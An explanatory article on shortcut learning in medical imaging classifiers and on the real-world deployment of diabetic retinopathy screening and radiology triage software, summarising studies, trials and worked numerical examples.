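A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal markers helped, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

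This doesn't yet show that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of the pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
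|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on internal test images and on images from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the internal AUROC rose. The Indiana AUROC seemed to fall, but its confidence intervals overlap.

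The hospital is a confounder because it affects how the image looks and is also associated with pneumonia. The image's appearance therefore correlates with pneumonia even where the lungs show nothing. Referral patterns create such confounders whenever they send sicker patients to particular hospitals, departments or machines.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

Several of the same researchers then studied a single health system in much more detail in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. They used 17,587 of these, including 572 that showed a fracture, to train models to predict 20 facts from the image alone: whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 process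 variables, such as the scanner, the date and the technician.

The models predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture. An X-ray doesn't show the order form, but urgent patients may go to particular machines or lie in a different position. Without any image, the process variables predicted the fracture with an AUROC of 0.89.

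The researchers used *matching* to test whether the image model was detecting fractures or recognising the kind of patient and visit that tends to involve a fracture. For each X-ray with a fracture, they picked one without a fracture from a patient as similar as possible on a chosen list of variables.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 hip X-rays, 100 of which show fractures. Some were taken on a scanner in the emergency department and the rest on one in an outpatient clinic. A useless classifier could recognise the scanner and flag every emergency image.

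| | All X-rays | Matched by scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures (emergency, clinic) | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |
| Non-fractures (emergency, clinic) | 180, 720 | 80, 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The classifier appears reasonably accurate on the full set of X-rays. In the matched set, the scanner is equally common among X-rays with and without fractures, so recognising it doesn't help. A classifier that detected the fracture itself would keep its accuracy on both sets.

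Badgeley and colleagues made their matching stricter in steps. The false alarm rates below come from an earlier version of the study with the same title (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018).

| Non-fracture X-rays in the test | AUROC | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 | 26% |
| A random sample | 0.77 | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 | 45% |
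| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 0.52 | 63% |

All five tests used the same 207 fracture images, and the model caught about three-quarters of them each time. The AUROC fell because the model also flagged the X-rays of similar patients without fractures. Researchers more often match patients on age and sex alone, which would not have revealed the problem.

The final AUROC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is strong evidence that most of this model's apparent skill came from the circumstances of the X-ray. It doesn't show that software can't detect fractures. To compare many models quickly, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers, which were unlikely to preserve a thin fracture line. The model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. The fracture model also had few fractures to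 learn from.

Matching also makes a test harder for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. The matched patients without fractures were mostly old, and many had recently fallen. Their hips may have looked more like broken ones than a typical patient's would, so even a model with some real skill could lose accuracy. Software had inferred the labels from radiologists' notes, and some images labeled as fractures may not have shown a visible one.

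The researchers then repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. Gale's team had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and partly hand-checked labels. Their software first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cropping out the image edges, where markers and text appear. Fewer process variables were available for matching in Adelaide, so the test could have missed a shortcut. Still, an AUROC of 0.99 makes one unlikely, and the result is good evidence that software can separate fracture detection from much of the hospital's routine.

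### When the treatment gives away the disease

Even the Adelaide model was less reliable for some patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that the model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Their more troubling example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and collapses the lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain.

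A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax cases by whether a drain was present. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. The overall figure mainly reflected performance on treated patients, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

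An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the network was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. In an emergency department, it might miss a pneumothorax because nobody had treated the patient yet. Zech and colleagues had also raised this danger.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, since a pneumothorax large enough to need a drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two datasets, a pneumothorax classifier gave higher scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

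Unlike the metal markers, this shortcut could go undetected in external validation, the usual safeguard. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network that detects drains could pass at a dozen new hospitals.

### Covid-19 images from two sources

In 2020, many teams built Covid-19 detectors by combining X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also separated infected from uninfected patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

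The researchers then altered individual images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's predicted odds of Covid-19 for the positive one fell by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds. The networks also responded to changes in the lungs, so they had probably learned something about the disease.

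Using images from a single region didn't solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, and these networks did badly on the first set. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four Covid-19 datasets. It found differences in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was the Spanish collection that had supplied DeGrave's positives. This suggests that joining collections caused much of the problem, although the later study checked for only some kinds of shortcut.

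### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

The networks in these studies learned from at most a few hundred thousand X-rays. Developers now often start from a *foundation model*, a network already trained on a very large collection of images. They leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. The broader training might reduce reliance on shortcuts, but the evidence so far shows only a partial improvement.

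Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained to pair X-rays with text. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset.

One of the five, MedCLIP, later looked much less dependent on drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a classifier on MedCLIP's output and measured an AUROC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. But a small gap between the groups doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a drain can't help to rank patients in a group where everyone has one. The drain labels were also doubtful. Software had marked a drain in 46% of the patients without pneumothorax,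 which seems far too many, and had missed visible drains in three of five images that the researchers inspected.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran a more direct test. In their training images, 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without it. They then tested each classifier on two groups. In the "aligned" group, every patient with pneumothorax has a drain and nobody else does, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In the "misaligned" group, only the patients without pneumothorax have drains, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

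| Model | AUROC, aligned | AUROC, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network, fully trained on these images | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP (foundation model) | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight (foundation model) | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The conventional network usually rated a healthy lung with a drain as more likely to be collapsed than a collapsed lung without one. The foundation models did clearly better but still lost most of their skill when the presence or absence of a drain suggested the wrong answer. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the link between drains and disease and used only 100 test images, so the results show that the models can rely on this shortcut, but not how often they would do so on a ward.

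Foundation models also seem to carry a lot of information about where an image came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared which images 18 public models treated as similar. For chest X-rays, agreement between models depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. But Sourget and colleagues caution that a model's output can contain information that a classifier doesn't use for a diagnosis.

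### Do the remedies hold at new hospitals?

Kina and Petersen's remedy adjusts the scores and leaves the foundation model alone. A classifier trained on their images learns that pneumothorax is common among patients with drains and rare among the rest, and it shifts its scores to fit. The remedy removes this shift by converting both groups to the same prevalence. If *r* is the original score, π the prevalence in the patient's group and π* the common prevalence, the new score is

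r′ = (π*/π) r ÷ [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

Suppose pneumothorax affects 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without, and the scores are adjusted to a common prevalence of 50%. A score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain falls to 0.33, and a score of 0.40 for a patient without one rises to 0.67, so the untreated patient now ranks first.

Kina and Petersen fitted the adjustment to held-out images instead of applying the formula directly. It raised the conventional network's AUROC in the misaligned group from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had learned some real signs of pneumothorax. MedSigLIP's AUROC in that group rose from 0.568 to 0.874, but its AUROC in the aligned group fell from 0.893 to 0.757. The method requires a person or another program to identify whether each new patient has a drain. It also handles only shortcuts that the developers already know about, and Kina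 and Petersen did not test it at a hospital outside their datasets.

Another method trains a network to imitate a "teacher" network that learned from unbiased data. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested this method partly on images from outside the training datasets. However, the shortcuts in the tests were artificial, such as added noise that matched the label perfectly, so it is unclear how well the method would handle shortcuts that arise from real hospital routines.

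Accuracy sometimes carries over well even without a special remedy. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH's images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the findings that both places had labelled. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

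With an alert threshold chosen at the NIH, the same network caught 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there but less than 1% at Stanford, even though it still ranked Stanford's patients well by how likely they were to have the condition. A hospital could fix much of this problem by choosing its own threshold, as with Epic's sepsis model, but it would need labelled local images and someone to check them.

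As a further safeguard, many developers offer *saliency maps*, heatmaps that show which parts of the image influenced the prediction. They are meant to help a radiologist notice when a classifier relies on the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps' hottest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined in at most 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists. Measuring how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest barely improved error detection beyond what the network's own confidence already provided. DeGrave and colleagues had used such maps to discover that their networks relied on markers. The maps may therefore help researchers audit a whole dataset, but they are a poor way to detect errors in individual patients.

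### When context is legitimate

Radiologists also use context when they read X-rays. They see the reason for the request and often know that the patient fell or came from intensive care. Badgeley and colleagues note that radiologists interpret images better with this information. If an urgent order makes a fracture more likely, there is a case for letting software use it too.

Badgeley and colleagues reasonably accept that an autonomous system can benefit from patient and process variables, even if nobody knows that it uses them. Their most accurate model combined the image with both kinds of variable and had an AUROC of 0.91.

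The argument is weaker when the program advises a radiologist who already has the same information. In the made-up hospital with two scanners, 80 of the 260 emergency X-rays show a fracture, so a radiologist who knows that a patient came through the emergency department should start from a risk of 31%. The classifier then flags the image. Based on its published sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a flag appears to multiply the odds of a fracture by four, so she raises her estimate to 64%. But the classifier only recognised the emergency scanner, so she has counted the same fact twice and the true risk is still 31%.

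Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake by combining the image model's score with the other variables as if they were independent. The AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that accounted for the overlap, so double counting did little harm to the ranking of patients. It can do more harm to each patient's estimated risk, which the AUROC doesn't measure and which a doctor may use to decide on further scans.

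Context also has to mean the same thing wherever the software is used. If Mount Sinai bought new portable machines for its wards, a classifier that had linked the old ones to pneumonia would no longer detect that clue or would apply it to the wrong patients, even though nobody had changed the software. A written field recording "inpatient ward" would still be correct after the machines were replaced.

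A chest drain can't help a classifier find new cases of pneumothorax, however reliable the association is, because somebody has usually made the diagnosis before the drain is inserted. It could be useful to a program that counts past cases for research. The same distinction between finding new cases and counting past ones applies to antibiotic orders in sepsis prediction. To find out whether a pneumothorax classifier is fit for an emergency department, a hospital should test it on patients who have not yet been treated.

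If software receives the context as a separate input, a radiologist can see what it used. Vision-language models now make this easy because they accept an image and text together, but they can give the text too much weight. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues found that text dominated these models' decisions about chest X-rays and that irrelevant history influenced them. In *MC-CXR* (2026), a misleading reason for the request reversed 45.6% of the answers that models had got right from the image alone, and a misleading preliminary note reversed 78.1%.

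These tests used deliberately misleading text, so they don't show how often context would help in routine practice, when the request is usually accurate. A simpler check is to change the image and keep the text the same. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with others that had the opposite label, so a correct "yes" should have become a "no". Four systems that did use the image still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

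## Eye screening in Thailand and India

Researchers mostly tested the X-ray classifiers on stored images. Clinics used Google's software for diabetic eye disease on new photographs that nurses took, and patients had to decide whether to act on the results.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most people with this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, notice nothing until it is advanced. Half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the last stage, go blind within five years, but laser treatment and injections into the eye make this much less likely, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people who feel well and send those with signs of disease to a specialist.

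A patient benefits only if her photograph is graded correctly, she attends the referral appointment, and treatment saves her sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most of the evidence on retinopathy software concerns only the grade. A programme can grade nearly every photograph correctly while few of its patients reach a specialist, and seeing a specialist doesn't help a patient if the hospital can't treat her.

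### From stored photographs to a nurse's camera

Google's first major result came in 2016. Gulshan and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 128,000 photographs that ophthalmologists (eye doctors) had graded. They tested it on two other collections for *referable* retinopathy (roughly, disease at the moderate stage or worse). Brant and colleagues list the results at two alert thresholds.

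| Test photographs | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (9,963) | Higher | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| United States (9,963) | Lower | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France (1,748) | Higher | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| France (1,748) | Lower | 96.1% | 93.9% |

These figures approached or exceeded those of individual ophthalmologists. But the test used existing photographs, and nobody had to travel because of a result.

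Thailand had an obvious use for such software because it had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 3,000, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of these doctors practised in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically work. The health ministry had set up a national screening programme in 2013. Staff take one photograph of each eye, without drops to widen the pupil, and trained graders in each region decide who needs to see an ophthalmologist, according to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*. The screening is free for patients.

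Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that a nurse looked at each photograph first. Most nurses could recognise that something was wrong, but not how serious it was. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one said. Nurses emailed the normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the replies typically took another one to two weeks. A patient at the start of a batch could therefore wait a month or more. For photographs that looked abnormal, some nurses used instant messaging, which usually brought an answer within days and occasionally within hours.

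Software could give the answer while the patient was still in the clinic. The nurses also hoped to learn from its grades and to cite them when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said of the doctors.

### The photographs the software rejected

Over eight months, Beede's team regularly visited eleven clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about their work. Google and its Thai partners were measuring the software's accuracy in clinics during the same period. The fieldwork shows how problems arose but not how common each one was. Beede worked for Google, so she had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

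The software checks the quality of each image before grading it. If the quality is too low, it labels the image "ungradable" and the patient gets no grade. In the Thai clinics this happened to more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on Beede and colleagues' study.

Much of the trouble came from the lighting in the rooms where nurses photographed patients' eyes. A retinal camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which opens wide only in the dark or with drops. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and some of the pictures came out blurred or with dark areas. Handheld cameras make the problem worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in the share of gradable images when field workers use them on undilated pupils.

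At first, nurses had to refer patients to a specialist whenever the software could not grade their photographs. Patients were told to visit another clinic on another day, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost wages. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they could see no disease in the picture. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs in the hope that the software would accept them.

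The software also ran on remote servers, so clinics had to upload each photograph, and queues grew where the internet connection was slow. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral would require time, travel and money, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. This was a reasonable way to spare patients a needless trip, but it could also distort an accuracy study, because the results exclude anyone who doesn't take part. If nurses mainly discouraged people who lived far from a hospital, the study missed some of the patients the software was supposed to help most.

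### Who pays for a strict quality threshold

The quality threshold helps prevent missed diagnoses. A dark patch in a photograph can hide a bleeding vessel, so software that graded every photograph would sometimes classify a patient with serious disease as healthy. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set the threshold to accept only better photographs so that grading would be more accurate.

A strict image-quality threshold has almost no downside in a laboratory test. It can even raise the published accuracy if researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity only on gradable photographs, because it excludes the difficult ones. In a clinic, each time the system rejects a photograph, a nurse has to retake it or the patient has to travel.

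A hypothetical programme shows the trade-off. It screens 1,000 people, 10% of whom have sight-threatening disease, and refers everyone whose photograph is ungradable. The software grades 800 clear photographs with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Another 100 are so poor that nobody could grade them. The remaining 100 are mediocre, and the software could grade them with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A strict quality threshold rejects the mediocre photographs, and a lenient one accepts them.

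| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable photographs | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy people referred because of an ungradable photograph | 180 | 90 |
| Healthy people referred because of a wrong grade | 36 | 54 |
| People with disease whom the programme doesn't refer | 4 | 6 |

The strict threshold leads to specialist referrals for two more people with disease, but also for 72 more healthy people. That may be worthwhile for patients who live near the hospital.

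It also assumes that people who are referred go to the specialist. Ten of the people with mediocre photographs have disease. The strict threshold refers all ten because their photographs count as unreadable, while the lenient one refers the eight in whom it finds signs of disease. Suppose that four in ten people attend when they hear only that their photograph was unreadable, and six in ten attend when they hear that they have signs of disease. Then about four of these people reach a specialist under the strict threshold and about five under the lenient one. The strict threshold could therefore bring fewer of them to treatment, even though it refers more.

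Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the researchers in the Thai study changed the rules as a compromise, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs and the patient's records before any referral. This spared some patients a journey and lost wages, but it depended on specialists' time, which was already scarce in Thailand.

An ungradable photograph can be a sign of a real eye problem. A cataract can cloud the picture, and a patient with a cataract may well need an eye doctor. Nurses can retake a photograph blurred by a shaky camera, but retakes won't help when the cause is a cataract.

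### Accuracy in working clinics

The accuracy study ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients. The software gave its results on the spot, and retina specialists with advanced training supplied the reference grades. For vision-threatening disease, the software was right 94.7% of the time, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%.

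Regional retina specialists also checked every photograph as a safeguard, as a second radiologist does with each mammogram in many breast-screening programmes. The specialists' specificity (95.5%) was about the same as the software's, but their sensitivity (84.8%) was lower. The researchers scored the software's own grades, so the specialists' checks can't have inflated its accuracy.

This is strong evidence that the system could still grade images well in ordinary clinics. The patients were a somewhat selected group, since the researchers excluded those with known severe retinopathy, earlier retinal surgery or eyes that staff could not photograph. Because specialists looked at every picture, the study doesn't show how patients would fare without that check.

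Screening led to referrals for 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. The reasons included retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), ungradable photographs and poor eyesight. At that rate, screening all 4.5 million Thais with diabetes once would produce about 1.4 million referrals, more than 900 for every ophthalmologist in the country. Some of these patients would need an eye doctor under any system, but faster grading alone doesn't increase the number of appointments available.

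In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) made the related objection that the expected benefits, such as better attendance at referrals and less work for human graders, were "implied but unproven". They also warned that specialist care might not be available even for patients who tried to attend. The study's accuracy figures can't show whether the benefits would follow or whether care would be available.

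### After 600,000 screenings in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, a partner of Google in southern India since 2018, has used the software on a much larger scale. The software had screened about 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu by the time Brant and colleagues checked its performance. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily. The team sampled photographs at random about every three months from 2019 to 2023, for a total of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

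Among the gradable photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It graded four patients with such advanced disease too low, but still as moderate, which is enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore reported that none of the patients with severe or proliferative retinopathy would have gone without a referral. The sample contained only 146 such patients, so a true miss rate of 1% or 2% remains possible. When the researchers added macular oedema, 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease would have gone without a referral.

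The X-ray classifiers had learned traces of particular scanners and hospitals, so it is reassuring that the retinal software did well on a sample from 45 sites and three makes of camera. But its results may be too favorable, because the researchers left out photographs on which the three graders couldn't agree, and those probably included some of the hardest cases.

Image quality remained a problem, even though staff at the clinics had more chances to get a usable photograph than staff in the Thai programme. They took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, used drops to widen the pupils. The software still rejected 20.9% of the sampled photographs as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The difference is 351 photographs, so the software rejected at least that many that the ophthalmologists could read.

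| Sampled photographs | Software | Ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable for retinopathy | 947 | 596 |
| Moderate retinopathy or worse | 674 | 557 |

The clinics referred patients both for retinopathy and for photographs the software rejected, so poor image quality may have caused more referrals than retinopathy did. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses or pupils that don't open fully. Brant and colleagues say Google could adjust the quality threshold for each institution. To choose a good threshold, an institution would need to know how far its patients live from an eye hospital and how many keep their appointments.

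Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. They applied the 3.7% rate in their sample to all 600,000 screenings. Some of the people referred may never have seen a specialist.

### Whether an immediate answer brings patients to a specialist

Patients referred to an eye clinic after screening often don't go. In the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, only 42% of those referred by the screening programme went, according to the ISRCTN entry for a trial there. Software might help because it gives the result while a nurse is still with the patient and can explain it.

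*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies of this question from four countries. Patients in the software groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The researchers rate this as low-certainty evidence because the studies' results varied widely and most studies also added something else, such as reminder messages or a phone call to book the appointment.

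The largest effect came from ACCESS, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in the United States. In the software group, 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal result (64%) saw an eye doctor, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the comparison group. But staff had referred everyone in the comparison group for a routine eye examination, whether or not they had any sign of disease. These figures therefore compare patients who had just learned of an abnormal result, which is a good reason to see a doctor, with patients who hadn't.

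ACCESS gives clearer evidence about whether patients get examined. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that everyone in the software group had an eye examination, because it took place during a visit to the diabetes clinic. In the comparison group, 22% had one. With the software, young patients whose photographs were normal did not need a second trip.

A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of speed better. The software had already found referable disease in all 275 participants. Researchers randomly assigned them to get their results either immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the photograph. Attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed ones. A more sensitive test can't explain this difference, since the same software had selected both groups. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048),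 so the true effect could be small.

Charles Cleland and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran a much larger trial in Tanzania, using different software, SELENA+. They randomised 2,378 people into two groups. In one group, staff gave patients the software's result at once and counselled those who needed a referral face to face. In the other, a trainee ophthalmologist graded the photographs two to four weeks later, and staff gave the same counselling by telephone.

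Xinhua's *AI-assisted screening helps people with diabetes get timely eye care* (2026) reports that, of the people who truly had referable retinopathy, 35.9% in the software group attended an eye clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the ordinary group. Those who went did so after an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the ordinary group.

The trial's main measure was better than most because it counted everyone British-certified graders judged to have referable disease, not only those the software or the trainee had flagged. A patient whose disease was missed and who stayed at home counted as a failure, so the result covers both correct grading and completed referral.

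The eight-week limit probably made the difference look larger than it would be after a year. A patient in the ordinary group who got her phone call after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend, while one in the software group had all eight. Some patients who missed the limit may have attended later, though delay matters in a progressive disease. Even in the software group, nearly two-thirds of the patients with referable disease did not attend within eight weeks.

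Neither speed nor conversation strictly requires software. Leigh and colleagues note that a human grader, on site or on live video, could also give an immediate answer. Finding enough graders is difficult. Cheap reminders may do as much for attendance. In a randomised trial in rural China, two automated text messages raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9% without any AI, according to *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities*.

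The evidence on attendance is weaker for Google's own system. In *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) tested it at a Thai community hospital, alternating weekly between the software and human graders. The software led to 201 referrals among 645 patients. A retina specialist agreed with 129 of these referrals, and 115 of those 129 patients (89.1%) attended.

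That rate is impressive, but the human-graded weeks aren't a fair comparison. In those weeks, staff sent only 11 patients directly to the referral centre, eight of whom went, and booked another 164 to see a visiting ophthalmologist. Patients in the software weeks also got text reminders. The new digital records at least let the programme count how many referred patients attended, which it had not known before.

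Suppose 100 people have sight-threatening disease. With the Thai specialists' sensitivity of about 85% and Rwanda's lower attendance of about 40%, 34 of them would reach an eye doctor. Using the software's grades instead, with a sensitivity of 91%, would raise this to 36. Also raising attendance to 51.5% would bring it to 47. In this example, better attendance adds several times as many people as better grading.

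### Treatment and sight

Few studies follow patients any further. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* describes a centre that used AI alongside ordinary screening. Staff referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist, but researchers could find out what happened to only 25. Seven of the 25 had retinopathy, of whom two received injections into the eye and one had laser treatment. Six patients had cataract surgery.

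Even a full count of treatments wouldn't show how much sight a programme had saved, since some patients would have kept their vision anyway and others arrive too late. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare places that use the software with places that don't. The Tanzanian trial planned to count first treatments, which is a step in that direction, and the country's health ministry has committed to using AI in eye screening in several regions, according to LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Google has licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand who aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to its *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Researchers could use either expansion to make the comparison if the clinics record what happens after the referral.

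The best-known evidence that retinopathy screening saves sight comes from a programme that relied on human graders. England launched its national service in 2003, and blindness from retinopathy has since fallen, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Better diabetes treatment may have contributed to the fall. England also had hospitals that could treat the patients the graders referred.

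## Brain scans and mammograms: where software enters a radiologist's work

The Thai and Indian eye clinics used software to grade photographs in places that had no eye specialist. A hospital radiology department already has specialists, and one of them will usually read a scan whether or not software has checked it first. The software can still help by changing which scan the radiologist opens next, what she notices in it, or whether a colleague also reads it. How much it helps depends on what the radiologists would have done without it.

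### Scans in a queue

Bleeding inside the skull shows up on a CT scan, which builds cross-sections of the head from X-rays. Half of the deaths from this bleeding occur within the first 24 hours, according to *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021). Radiologists rarely miss the bleeding once they open the scan, but the scan may sit in a queue first. Triage software checks each scan within minutes and flags those that seem to show bleeding. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 triage products for various conditions.

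A flag saves time only if scans are waiting and the flag changes their order. Suppose five scans are waiting for one radiologist, who needs ten minutes for each.

| Scan, in order of arrival | Wait without software | Wait if the bleed moves to the top |
|---|---|---|
| A, normal | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B, normal | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| C, blocked artery | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| D, normal | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
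| E, bleeding | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |

The patient with the bleed gets a reading 40 minutes sooner, and the other four patients each wait ten minutes longer. Those ten minutes may matter for the patient with the blocked artery, which is also an emergency. The flag saves no time if the radiologist sees it but still reads the scans in order of arrival, or if E is the only scan waiting.

Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, use queueing theory to calculate such effects for a department where scans arrive at random. In the simplest case, one radiologist finishes the scan in front of her before opening a flagged one, and every scan takes the same average time *S*. Let ρ be the share of her time that all the incoming scans take up, and ρ₊ the share that the flagged ones take up. The average waits are

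without software: Sρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

flagged scans: Sρ ÷ (1 − ρ₊)

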